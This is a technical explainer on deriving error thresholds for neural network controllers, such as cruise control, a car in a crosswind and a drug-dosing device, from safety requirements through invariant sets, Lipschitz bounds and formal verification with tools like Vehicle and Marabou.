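# Deriving error thresholds for learned controllers from system safety requirements

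## The control loop, the learned component and what "error" means

A learned controller is a trained neural network that chooses a machine's actions, such as how hard a car brakes, which way an aircraft turns or how fast a satellite's wheels spin. Often its designers already have a slower or bulkier control law that they trust, called the reference controller, and they train the network to reproduce it. The copy is never exact, and an error threshold is the largest deviation from the reference for which the safety argument for the whole machine still holds. Designers derive this threshold by working backwards from what the machine must never do to a number that a program can check on the network. The methods come partly from control theory, which has long dealt with wind, friction and bad sensors, and partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of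 programs for all inputs instead of testing some of them.

### The loop

Adaptive cruise control makes a convenient example, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it as theirs. A car follows another car that drives at constant speed, and adjusts its own acceleration so as not to hit it. Two numbers describe the situation: the gap d in metres, and the closing speed v in metres per second, which is positive while the rear car is gaining. Together they form the state, x = (d, v). A radar (the sensor) measures the state, the controller turns the measurement into a commanded acceleration u, and the cars respond. The cars and the road are the plant. If the controller acts every Δt seconds, basic mechanics gives this plant model:

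$$d_{k+1} = d_k - \Delta t\, v_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2 (u_k + w_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \Delta t\,(u_k + w_k)$$

Here k is the step number and w is the disturbance, an uncommanded acceleration caused by, for example, a downhill slope or a gust from behind. Engineers cannot predict w, but they can usually give a limit on its size, and safety proofs depend on that limit.

The loop is closed because each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. If a controller brakes slightly too weakly, the gap is slightly smaller one step later, and the controller's next action has to respond to that smaller gap. Errors can therefore cancel or accumulate, and which happens does not depend on the network alone.

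Real loops have the same parts. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first neural network to control a satellite's orientation in orbit. Once per second, software on board the 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube estimates the satellite's orientation from a gyroscope, and the network returns torques for three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by changing speed. The team trained the network entirely in simulation. Shortly before launch, they learned that the wheels became hard to measure and control below 350 revolutions per minute, which shows that a plant model is an approximation too. *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2026) reports a second flight.

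### Why networks end up in loops

One reason is speed. Model predictive control, a widely used method, solves an optimisation problem over the predicted near future at every step and applies the first action of the solution. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, timed such a controller on a laptop. For a simulated chemical reactor, it took 20.73 milliseconds per action on average, and a network trained to imitate it took 0.59 milliseconds. Their simulated drone needs a new action every 50 milliseconds, but the optimisation sometimes took 214 milliseconds. The network never took more than 2 milliseconds.

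Limited memory is another reason to use a learned component. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its turn advisories in a table of about 600 million numbers. The table takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) replaced it with a 2.4-megabyte neural network.

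Some inputs also leave designers little choice but to use a network. Nobody can write a formula that turns a camera image into a distance, so a network does this, either as a separate perception component or combined with the controller.

None of these networks exactly matches the function it replaces. Training fits a finite set of weights to a finite set of examples, and as Alsmeier and colleagues point out, accuracy on the examples does not guarantee accuracy at the states between them. Some functions are also hard to approximate. In parts of the ACAS Xu table, the scores drop by 15 points or more across a sharp line. A network computes a continuous function, so it smooths the drop and errs on both sides of the line. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, raise the more basic problem that for many networks the examples are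 the only description of the intended behaviour, so there is no complete function to compare the network with. This is true of the satellite controllers, because their designers trained them by trial and error in simulation. For such a network, "error" has to mean an action outside some range that a proof allows.

Where a reference controller κ does exist, the error of the network κ_NN at state x is

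$$e(x) = \kappa_{NN}(x) - \kappa(x)$$

and the machine receives the action κ(x) + e(x). *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) takes it as given that e cannot be zero everywhere, and then notes something useful. On a bounded set of states both controllers have bounded outputs, so the error has a finite limit. Knowing that a limit exists is a long way from knowing its value, though.

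### What the system must guarantee

Safety requirements on a loop come in two kinds. One kind names a forbidden set of states and demands that the loop never enter it. For the cruise control the forbidden set is d ≤ 0, a collision. For ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues take every state with less than 500 feet between the two aircraft. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give the current formal version: from every permitted starting state, under every permitted disturbance, no trajectory may meet the unsafe states at any step. (Their definition of "safe" also requires every trajectory to arrive at a goal.)

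The other kind accepts that harm can happen and limits its probability. Such a limit is called a quantitative safety objective. Clavière and colleagues quote an example from aviation, where a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion flight hours. These objectives suit systems in which chance significantly affects the outcome. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which an agent walks on a slippery floor with a pit in the middle. The agent moves in the chosen direction 70 percent of the time and in each of the other three directions 10 percent of the time. One step from the pit, even the best choice leaves a 10 percent chance of falling in, so no controller could meet an absolute requirement there. Further away, the chance is smaller but not zero, so a yes-or-no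 analysis would still mark the system as unsafe.

Three mathematical ideas carry most of the proofs.

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² and there is no disturbance. Reducing the closing speed from v to zero takes v²/12 metres, or 12 metres at 12 m/s. The states with d > v²/12 form an invariant set for a controller that brakes fully, because braking shrinks the gap and the remaining stopping distance at the same rate. None of these states is a collision, so a car that starts in the set never crashes.

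A reachable set contains all states that the loop can enter from given starting states. If the gap starts anywhere between 40 and 42 metres and the closing speed stays at 2 m/s, then after one second the gap is between 38 and 40 metres, and the reachable set for that second covers every gap from 38 to 42 metres. Reachable sets are harder to compute for realistic plants. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, note that for nonlinear systems in continuous time no algorithm can always decide whether the loop reaches a given state. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If this larger set contains no forbidden states, the system is safe; otherwise the analysis is inconclusive.

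A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. With Δt = 0.1 seconds, changing the commanded acceleration by 1 m/s² changes the next closing speed by 0.1 m/s, so the Lipschitz constant from action to next closing speed is 0.1. In general, L is a Lipschitz constant of a function g if ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b in the region of interest.

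### Three measures of error

Designers quote three different numbers for how wrong a network is, and they are not interchangeable:

- The average error is the mean of |e(x)| over a set of test states. Machine-learning practice usually reports a relative of it, the mean squared error.
- The worst-case error is the maximum of |e(x)| over every state in a stated region, tested or not.
- The probability of a wrong output is the chance that |e(x)| exceeds some tolerance when x comes from a stated distribution of situations. For a controller that picks from a short list of actions, it is the chance of a wrong pick.

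Suppose a network that imitates the cruise controller is tested on 10,000 states recorded in traffic. Its acceleration is off by 0.01 m/s² in 9,990 of them and by 3 m/s² in the other ten. The average error is (9,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 3) / 10,000, or about 0.013 m/s². If the safety argument allows errors of up to 0.2 m/s², the average is well below the threshold, but the worst error is fifteen times the threshold. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.1 percent in traffic like the recorded traffic. The ten bad states might be the ones with a short gap and a high closing speed. These barely affect the average because they are rare in ordinary driving, but they are where braking matters most. A car that closes at 12 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², where the reference would brake at 6 m/s², needs 24 metres instead of 12.

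A real network can have a small average error and a much larger worst-case error. In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, Bemporad (2026) trained a network on 100,000 random samples to imitate a small predictive controller. The mean squared error was 0.000624, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.025. The worst-case error was 0.3989, sixteen times as large, and the controller may change its command by at most 0.5 per step. Training on the same number of random samples to reduce the largest error instead of the average only lowered the worst case to 0.3982. Repeatedly searching for the state with the largest error, adding it to the training data and retraining lowered it to 0.0646 after a thousand rounds, with about 2,000 samples in all. These figures assume that each search found the true maximum, and Bemporad warns that such searches scale poorly as the number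 of inputs grows.

The largest error seen in testing is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Alsmeier and colleagues evaluated their reactor network at 16,000 states along simulated runs and found a mean error of 0.0000476 and a maximum of 0.000862. The same network errs by up to 0.00138 on its training data, so the maximum over those 16,000 states understates the worst case. Both values are far below the 0.05 for which they designed the loop, so the difference does not matter here, but it could with a tighter threshold.

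The ACAS Xu network of Julian and colleagues chose a different advisory from the lookup table in 2.02 percent of the table's states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was nonetheless lower with the network than with the table, at 1.272 against 1.546 in 10,000, apparently because the network interpolates between table entries better than the original lookup does. When the team split the network into 45 small, fast ones and compared them with a revised table, the probability was higher with the networks, at 1.846 against 1.472 in 10,000. Changes to the training data brought it down to 1.451. A rate of disagreement with the reference therefore cannot substitute for an accident rate, which depends on where the disagreements occur and what the plant does next. Julian and colleagues add that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour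 in every state.

### Checking the network, or the network and the plant

A guarantee for every state requires a verifier, a program that proves a property of a network for all inputs in a region or searches for an input that violates it. The entry on the tool CORA in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes two forms of verification. Open-loop verification concerns the set of outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs. Closed-loop verification concerns a network that controls something, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance over a period of time.

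An open-loop property of the cruise controller might be that, for every gap between 13 and 15 metres and every closing speed between 11 and 12 m/s, the network commands at least 5 m/s² of braking. Current verifiers check such properties well, and Akinwande and colleagues describe how graphics processors let them scale to large networks. But the property leaves out the physics of the plant, so proving it doesn't establish whether 5 m/s² is enough or where the car will be a second later. Katz and colleagues make the related complaint that a human designer usually picks the properties, and nothing ties the choice to the behaviour of the loop.

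Closed-loop verification accounts for the physics by computing the reachable set with the network in place, but it has gaps too. The analysis normally covers a fixed period. Clavière and colleagues use 20 seconds for an aircraft encounter, which is reasonable because the encounter ends when the other aircraft flies out of sensor range. A car trip has no such limit, and Teuber and colleagues note that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. The computed sets also grow with each step. On a benchmark with a 300-neuron controller, Dutta and colleagues found that the simple method, which bounds the network's output range and then the plant's response, became useless after two control steps. Their own method, which tracks how the output depends on the state, remained useful for twenty. *Closing the Loop* improves on earlier tools, but it starts from the observation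 that closed-loop verifiers do not yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of practical autonomous systems.

Any closed-loop result also depends on the accuracy of its models. This dependence is especially serious with a camera in the loop, because the analysis needs a model of every image the camera might deliver. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states that the guarantee covers the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful.

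### From requirement to threshold

A way around this trade-off is to split the work. A proof about the plant, done once and without the network, establishes how much interference the loop can absorb, and an open-loop check then shows that the network interferes less than that. Teuber and colleagues work this way, and so does *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller. The reasoning has four links:

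system requirement → tolerable disturbance → error threshold → check of the network

In the cruise control example, with numbers chosen for illustration, the gap must stay above zero. If unwanted accelerations of up to 0.5 m/s² can act on the car, full braking slows it by at least 5.5 m/s². The invariant set then shrinks to the states with d > v²/11, and the gap needed at 12 m/s grows from 12 metres to about 13. A reference controller that brakes in time keeps the car inside this smaller set, so the tolerable disturbance is 0.5 m/s². If slopes and gusts account for 0.3 m/s² of that, the remaining 0.2 m/s² is the error threshold, because the plant responds to a wrong command from the network just as it responds to a gust.

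Some proofs state the tolerable disturbance as a shift in the state rather than in the action. Dividing that shift by the Lipschitz constant from action to state gives the threshold on action error. If the loop can tolerate an extra 0.02 m/s of closing speed per step, and the constant from action to closing speed is 0.1, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 m/s².

The last step is to check the network alone for any state in the invariant set where |e(x)| exceeds 0.2. If a verifier proves that there is none, the car never leaves the set, however long it drives. An average error of 0.013 on recorded traffic does not prove this, because the error could still exceed 0.2 at some states in the set.

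## One derivation in full, for a car in a crosswind

*The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) gives a machine-checked proof that a small control program keeps a vehicle on a straight course in a changing crosswind. The vehicle never strays more than three units from its course, and it returns to the course whenever the wind holds steady for at least four sampling intervals. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) changes the problem slightly and replaces the program with a neural network. The car stays on the road as long as the network deviates by less than 1.25 from a certain control law, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive that number.

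### The model

The original problem is a useful first example, and the documentation of Imandra, a commercial theorem prover, works through it. All quantities are whole numbers, and the controller senses only which side of the course the vehicle is on. The proof uses an invariant set of 13 combinations of position and sideways drift (the vehicle's own sideways velocity plus the wind's). If the vehicle is in one of these 13 states, its next state is also one of them, whatever the wind does. The proof fails for a deliberately flawed controller, and Imandra finds a counterexample in which three successive gusts from the same side push the vehicle too far off course.

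In the version with a network, the road is 6 metres wide and p is the car's distance from the centre line, so the car is on the road when |p| ≤ 3. Time passes in steps of one unit, which lets velocities and positions be added directly. In each step the wind speed w changes by a shift g of at most 1. The sensor returns a reading s that differs from the true position by an error n of at most 0.25. The controller c receives the current and the previous reading and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity v:

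$$\begin{aligned} w_{k+1} &= w_k + g_{k+1} \\ p_{k+1} &= p_k + v_k + w_{k+1} \\ s_{k+1} &= p_{k+1} + n_{k+1} \\ v_{k+1} &= v_k + c(s_{k+1}, s_k) \end{aligned}$$

All variables start at zero. The wind and the car's velocity are unbounded, and the controller can change the velocity by any amount in one step, which no real car can do.

### Where 1.25 comes from

The reference controller is the law y − 2x, where x is the current reading and y is the previous one. This is equal to −x − (x − y). The first term cancels the car's present offset from the centre line, and the second cancels the distance it moved during the last step. If the car was at 0.4 metres, is now at 1.0, and the sensor is exact, the law returns 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6. If the wind stays the same, the car would drift another 0.6 metres to 1.6 without this correction, so the correction puts it exactly on the centre line.

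Call the network's deviation from this law r:

$$r(x, y) = c(x, y) - (y - 2x) = c(x, y) + 2x - y$$

The car's position one step after the controller acts is

$$\begin{aligned} p_{k+2} &= p_{k+1} + v_{k+1} + w_{k+2} \\ &= p_{k+1} + (v_k + w_{k+1}) + c(s_{k+1}, s_k) + g_{k+2} \\ &= 2p_{k+1} - p_k + c(s_{k+1}, s_k) + g_{k+2} \\ &= 2p_{k+1} - p_k + (s_k - 2s_{k+1} + r) + g_{k+2} \\ &= r + g_{k+2} - 2n_{k+1} + n_k \end{aligned}$$

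The third line uses the fact that v + w is the distance the car just moved, p_{k+1} − p_k. The last line replaces each reading by the true position plus the sensor error, and the positions cancel. What remains is the network's deviation, one wind shift and three sensor errors' worth of noise, since the law doubles the current reading. In the worst case all of these push the same way:

$$|p_{k+2}| \le |r| + 1 + 3(0.25) = |r| + 1.75$$

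To keep this below 3, the deviation must stay below 3 − 1.75 = 1.25.

The argument also has to state which readings the limit applies to. A car on the road has |p| ≤ 3, so its sensor reads at most 3.25 in either direction. Daggitt and colleagues therefore require

$$|c(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25$$

The rest of the proof is by induction. In the first step only the wind acts, so the car is at most 1 metre off centre. After that, if the last two positions were on the road, the last two readings lie within 3.25, so the limit on r applies and the next position is also on the road. The car therefore stays on the road for any number of steps. In terms of invariant sets, the quantity that stays bounded is p + v + w, which is where the car would be next if the wind did not change. It always lies within 2 metres of the centre line, even if v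 and w each become very large.

Old errors do not accumulate in this loop, because the formula for the next position contains no error older than the previous reading's. This is specific to the law y − 2x and this very simple plant. Once deviations are allowed, the other half of the 1990 result no longer holds. In a steady wind the car may not return to the centre line, and the limit only keeps it within 2 metres.

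### Sensor and network share one budget

The derivation also works for sensor error bounds other than 0.25. If the sensor error is at most e, the same steps give a threshold of 3 − 1 − 3e = 2 − 3e for readings up to 3 + e.

| Largest sensor error (m) | Threshold for the network | Readings to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3 to 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | −3.1 to 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −3.25 to 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
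| 2/3 | 0 | −3.67 to 3.67 |

Half the road's width gives a margin of 3 metres. The wind uses 1 metre regardless of the design, which leaves 2 metres for the sensor and the network to share. Each centimetre of sensor error reduces the network's share by three centimetres. A more accurate network also allows a less accurate sensor. If a verifier shows that the network's deviation is always below 0.5, the sensor can err by up to 0.5 metres, twice the original allowance. At e = 2/3 the sensor error uses the full 2 metres, and with a worse sensor even the exact law can let the car leave the road.

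The factor of three comes from assuming that consecutive sensor errors have opposite signs. If the error is instead a constant offset n, the noise terms add up to −2n + n = −n, so an offset of 0.25 metres contributes 0.25 instead of 0.75. Designers who know that their sensor is biased rather than noisy could therefore justify a looser threshold, but they would need to prove a slightly different theorem.

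### When exceeding the threshold is dangerous

The derivation shows that the limit is sufficient. Whether it is also necessary depends on the readings at which the network breaks it. Take a network that returns 1.3 when both readings are zero, where the law returns 0. That is only 0.05 over the limit, but three steps from the start are enough to put the car off the road:

| Step | Wind shift | True position | Sensor error | Reading | Velocity after control |
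|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.05 | | | |

So at this pair of readings nobody could raise the threshold. (A deviation of exactly 1.25 would bring the car to exactly 3 metres, which still counts as on the road.)

The network's error can be larger near the edges of the road. If the sensor reads 3.2 and the car is on the road, the reading must be at least 0.2 too high. The next position is then at most r + 1 − 2(0.2) + 0.25 = r + 0.85, so the network could err by up to 2.15 towards that edge without taking the car off the road. Some readings never occur. If a network stays within 0.1 of the law for readings up to 2.1, the car never gets further than 0.1 + 1.75 = 1.85 metres from the centre, so the sensor never reads more than 2.1. This network's output at a reading of 3 therefore doesn't affect safety. A verifier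 that checks the limit without modelling the loop would still report an error there as a violation, and someone would then have to work out whether that reading could ever occur.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, a second paper on the same software, organise the proof into lemmas so that different programs can prove different parts. Let N be the network, E the function that converts readings in metres into the network's inputs, and U the function that converts its output back. The controller in the loop is then U(N(E(x, y))), and the proof has these parts:

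1. For every controller c, if c stays within 1.25 of y − 2x for readings up to 3.25, the car never leaves the road.
2. For every network, if the network meets the limit as expressed in its own units, the controller built from it meets the limit in metres.
3. This particular network meets the limit in its own units.

The induction above proves Lemma 1. The team carried it out in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which checks each step of a proof written by a person. Such provers handle induction well but networks badly. As of the 2024 paper, the largest network verified purely inside one had a few hundred neurons. The team therefore used an automatic verifier, Marabou, for Lemma 3. In the 2022 experiment, the network had over 20,000 nodes, and Marabou proved the property in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. The team admits that the task hardly needs a network and that 20,000 nodes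 are "complete overkill", so the figure is evidence about the tools, not about difficult control problems.

They chose Marabou partly because the limit compares the network's output with a quantity that depends on the input. Many of the faster verifiers of the time could only show that inputs in one region lead to outputs in another, which is not enough to measure the deviation from a target that varies with the input. Any threshold on the difference between a network and a reference controller requires the same kind of comparison.

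Since Lemma 1 covers every controller, it survives retraining. If the designers change the network, only Lemma 3 needs a new proof.

Daggitt and colleagues think existing methods were weakest at the step covered by Lemma 2. Engineers state requirements in metres and seconds, while a network works with scaled numbers that often have no obvious meaning. Theorem provers and verifiers are both badly suited to connecting the two, a problem the team calls the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, is a specification language and compiler meant to close this gap. The user writes the limit once, in metres, together with the conversion functions. Vehicle then produces queries for Marabou and a matching statement for the theorem prover. It can also produce a training penalty that grows as the network violates the limit on sampled inputs. Training with this penalty doesn't guarantee that the network meets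 the limit, so the check by Marabou is still necessary.

### From metres to network units

The car's network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so Vehicle's conversion maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto that range:

$$x_0 = \frac{x + 4}{8}, \qquad x_1 = \frac{y + 4}{8}$$

Eight metres become 1, and a sensor error of 0.25 metres becomes 0.03125. The largest readings, ±3.25, become 0.09375 and 0.90625. To translate the limit itself, put x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4 into it and write y₀ for the network's output, which has no scaling:

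$$c + 2x - y = y_0 + 2(8x_0 - 4) - (8x_1 - 4) = 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 - 4$$

This must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, so

$$2.75 < 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 < 5.25$$

A verifier searches for violations, so Vehicle gives it the negation of Lemma 3. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, shows the two queries that Vehicle generates. The first is for allowed inputs where the expression is at most 2.75, and the second is for those where it is at least 5.25. If neither query has a solution, Lemma 3 holds. Few people would see that these numbers come from a 3-metre road, or notice if one of them were wrong.

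The unit conversions are easy to get wrong. Positions need both the shift and the scaling, but errors need only the scaling. Applying the full formula to a sensor error of 0.25 gives 0.53125, which is seventeen times too large. Dividing the output limit of 1.25 by 8, as was done for the inputs, would make the requirement eight times too strict, and good networks would fail. If a network's output did use the scaled units and the limit stayed at 1.25, the verifier would accept deviations of up to 10 metres.

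Even the published listings contain examples. The 2022 paper prints an intermediate form of the specification in which each reading must be at least 3.25 and at most −3.25. No number satisfies this, so every network would pass. This is evidently a misprint, because the signs are correct in the paper's final queries. A later example is harder to dismiss as a misprint. In the Rocq version of the car's specification that accompanies the 2026 work described below, the conversion appears without brackets, as x + 4/8. Taken literally, this converts a reading of 3.25 to 3.75 instead of 0.90625, far outside the inputs that Marabou checked. The Agda version has the brackets. If the compiler did produce the Rocq listing as printed, Rocq would be given an assumption that nobody had checked.

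### Four theorem provers and a drug dose

Teuber and colleagues split the problem in the same way, but joined the proof about the plant and the proof about the network by hand. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues automate this step in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). They extended Vehicle from Agda to three more provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car's safety in all four. Each prover needed between 720 and 981 lines of new compiler code, plus supporting libraries. Vehicle's links to training and verification tools take up about 64,000 lines, so sharing them across provers saves a lot of work.

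All four provers treat the network as a function with unknown contents and take Marabou's result as an assumption, so the final theorem is only as reliable as Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. Someone could also retrain the network and forget to verify it again. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle guards against this by storing a fingerprint of the network file and rejecting the proof if the file has changed. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't have this protection yet. Vehicle also reasons about exact fractions, whereas real networks compute with rounded numbers.

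The 2026 paper's other case study is a device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic. The network receives the drug's concentration in the patient's blood along with temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a critical value C_safe. Unlike the car, the patient changes continuously between the controller's actions. A standard model gives the concentration at time t after a dose D:

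$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

Here V_d is the blood volume, and k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration peaks at t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e). The team assumes that doses are at least t* apart. By the time of a new dose, the drug from all earlier doses is then past its peak and can only decline, so it is enough to add the concentration at that moment to the peak of the new dose:

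$$C_{now} + C(N(\text{patient}), t^*) \le C_{safe}$$

A patient at 60 percent of the critical value may receive a dose that alone would peak at no more than 40 percent of that value. With the rates in the paper's example command, k_a = 3.5 and k_e = 4.5, a dose peaks at about 32 percent of D/V_d, so the largest safe dose is roughly 3.1 V_d (C_safe − C_now). This limit is a simple control envelope because it applies directly to the dose, without a reference controller, and changes with the patient's state instead of being a single number like 1.25.

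The exponentials in the formula are also hard to translate, because their values are generally irrational and Vehicle's queries need fractions. The specification therefore uses fractions slightly above and below the true values, combined so that they overestimate the peak, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between them. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The team trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons directly on the specification, and Marabou confirmed that the network meets the limit. According to the paper, this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

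The team built the network to show that the specification can be satisfied, but a network that always returned a dose of zero would satisfy it too. The limit rules out an overdose under a simplified model of the body. A separate test would have to show that the doses cure patients.

Both case studies also have limits that are linear in the network's inputs and output, as Marabou's queries require. The law y − 2x has this form, but the predictive controllers that networks often replace do not. The 2026 paper leaves out the standard closed-loop benchmarks because they need nonlinear specifications, and the solvers that can handle those do not yet work with Vehicle.

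## How a controller's error spreads through the loop

In the crosswind example, a wrong action changes the car's position for only one step, so a short calculation gives the threshold. Most plants take longer to recover, and in some the error grows. The general method is to treat the network's error as a disturbance on the control input and calculate how far it can push the state. Designers can measure this push against a run of the reference controller or against the edge of a safe set, and the choice greatly affects the threshold.

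### Error growth over n steps

The plant is x⁺ = f(x, u), where u is the action and x⁺ is the state one step after x. The network commands κ(x) + e(x), where κ(x) is the intended action and e(x) is the error, with |e(x)| ≤ ε at every state the system visits. If f is Lipschitz in u with constant L_u, one wrong action shifts the next state by at most L_u ε.

To follow the error further, start two runs from the same state, one with the network and one with the reference controller, and let d_k be the distance between them after k steps. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the reference loop, meaning the function that takes x to f(x, κ(x)). In each step, the reference loop turns the existing distance into at most L d_k, and the network's new error adds at most L_u ε:

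$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + L_u\,\varepsilon$$

The runs start together, so d_0 = 0, and repeated substitution gives

$$d_n \le (1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1})\,L_u\,\varepsilon = \frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}\,L_u\,\varepsilon$$

If L is below 1, the loop shrinks old errors at every step, and the distance never exceeds L_u ε/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, this limit is ten times the one-step error, however long the run. If L equals 1, the fraction is undefined, but the sum is n L_u ε, so the limit rises by the same amount each step. If L is above 1, the limit rises exponentially. With L = 1.2, it is 26 times the one-step error after ten steps and 187 times after twenty.

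Suppose the reference run stays at least a distance D from the unsafe states. The network is then safe for n steps if the upper bound on d_n is less than D. Solving this inequality for ε gives the threshold.

This formula can greatly overestimate the deviation because it applies the worst-case amplification at every step. In the crosswind example, the car's state can be described by its position and the distance it moved in the last step. If the distance between runs is the larger of the deviations in these two quantities, the reference loop has L = 1. For a network that errs by up to 1.25, the formula gives a bound of 12.5 metres after ten steps, but the true deviation in position never exceeds 1.25 metres.

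Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a condition that avoids part of this pessimism, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It compares two runs of the same loop with different inputs u and u′, and requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

$$\|x_{n+1} - x'_{n+1}\| \le C\rho^{n}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{n}\rho^{\,n-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

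The constant C allows a deviation to grow before it shrinks. The inputs to the reference loop are the errors that the network adds to the reference action, so if these errors are at most ε, the deviation never exceeds Cε/(1 − ρ).

### One plant, three thresholds

A plant with a single number as its state shows how much the threshold depends on choices that have nothing to do with the plant. Let

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u$$

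and require |x| ≤ 1. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 percent per step.

Suppose the reference controller is u = −0.7x. With the network's error e, the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + e. From any state in the safe set, the next state is at most 0.5 + ε from zero, so the safe set is invariant if ε is at most 0.5.

Suppose the reference is the weaker law u = −0.3x. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.9x + e, and the same argument gives a threshold of only 0.1.

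A third proof leaves out the controller's push back towards zero and uses only the plant's own factor of 1.2. This is valid for both laws, because the push only helps keep |x| small. The state starts at zero, so the growth formula with L = 1.2 limits |x| to 25.96 ε after ten steps, which gives a threshold of about 0.038.

| Reference controller | Factor per step in the proof | Threshold | Guarantee |
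|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x | 0.5 | 0.5 | any number of steps, from any safe state |
| u = −0.3x | 0.9 | 0.1 | any number of steps, from any safe state |
| either, with no credit for feedback | 1.2 | 0.038 | ten steps, from x = 0 |

Over twenty steps, the third threshold falls to 0.0054, although the loop has not become any less safe.

The error threshold therefore depends on the reference controller and the proof method as well as the plant. A network with a worst-case error of 0.08 fails the third threshold only because the proof is weak, since the network is safe as a copy of either law. A network with a worst-case error of 0.3 is safe if it copies the strong law. But if it copies the weak law and errs by 0.3 in the wrong direction at x = 1, the next state is 1.2, which is outside the safe set.

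A stronger reference law can raise the threshold, but only as far as the actuator allows. The law u = −1.2x would raise it to 1, because it cancels the state in one step, but it needs actions of up to 1.2, which the actuator may not be able to deliver. If the actuator is limited to 0.5, then at x = 1 the largest action only brings the state to 0.7, so no reference law can have a threshold above 0.3.

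### Margins at the boundary

The first two proofs never compare runs. They only check that the state cannot cross the edge of the safe set, and barrier functions extend this idea to plants with many variables and curved boundaries. The usual setting is continuous time, with a plant of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

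$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so h can fall quickly. On the boundary, α(h) is zero, so h cannot fall and the state cannot leave the set.

An action error of size ε changes the rate of h by at most |∇h(x)g(x)| ε. Let m(x) be the rate at which the reference controller raises h at a boundary point x. The safe set stays invariant as long as

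$$\varepsilon \le \min_{h(x)=0} \frac{m(x)}{|\nabla h(x)\,g(x)|}$$

which is the safety margin divided by the sensitivity to the input.

Suppose a robot is on a conveyor belt that carries it towards a wall at 0.3 m/s, and it must stay at least one metre away. The action u is the robot's own speed towards the wall, so its distance d changes at the rate −0.3 − u. Let h = d − 1 and α(h) = 0.5h. At one metre, the robot must drive away from the wall at 0.3 m/s or more. A reference that drives away at 0.5 m/s has a margin of 0.2 m/s, and since each unit of speed changes the rate of h by one unit, the threshold is also 0.2 m/s. If the reference drove away at exactly 0.3 m/s, the threshold would be zero.

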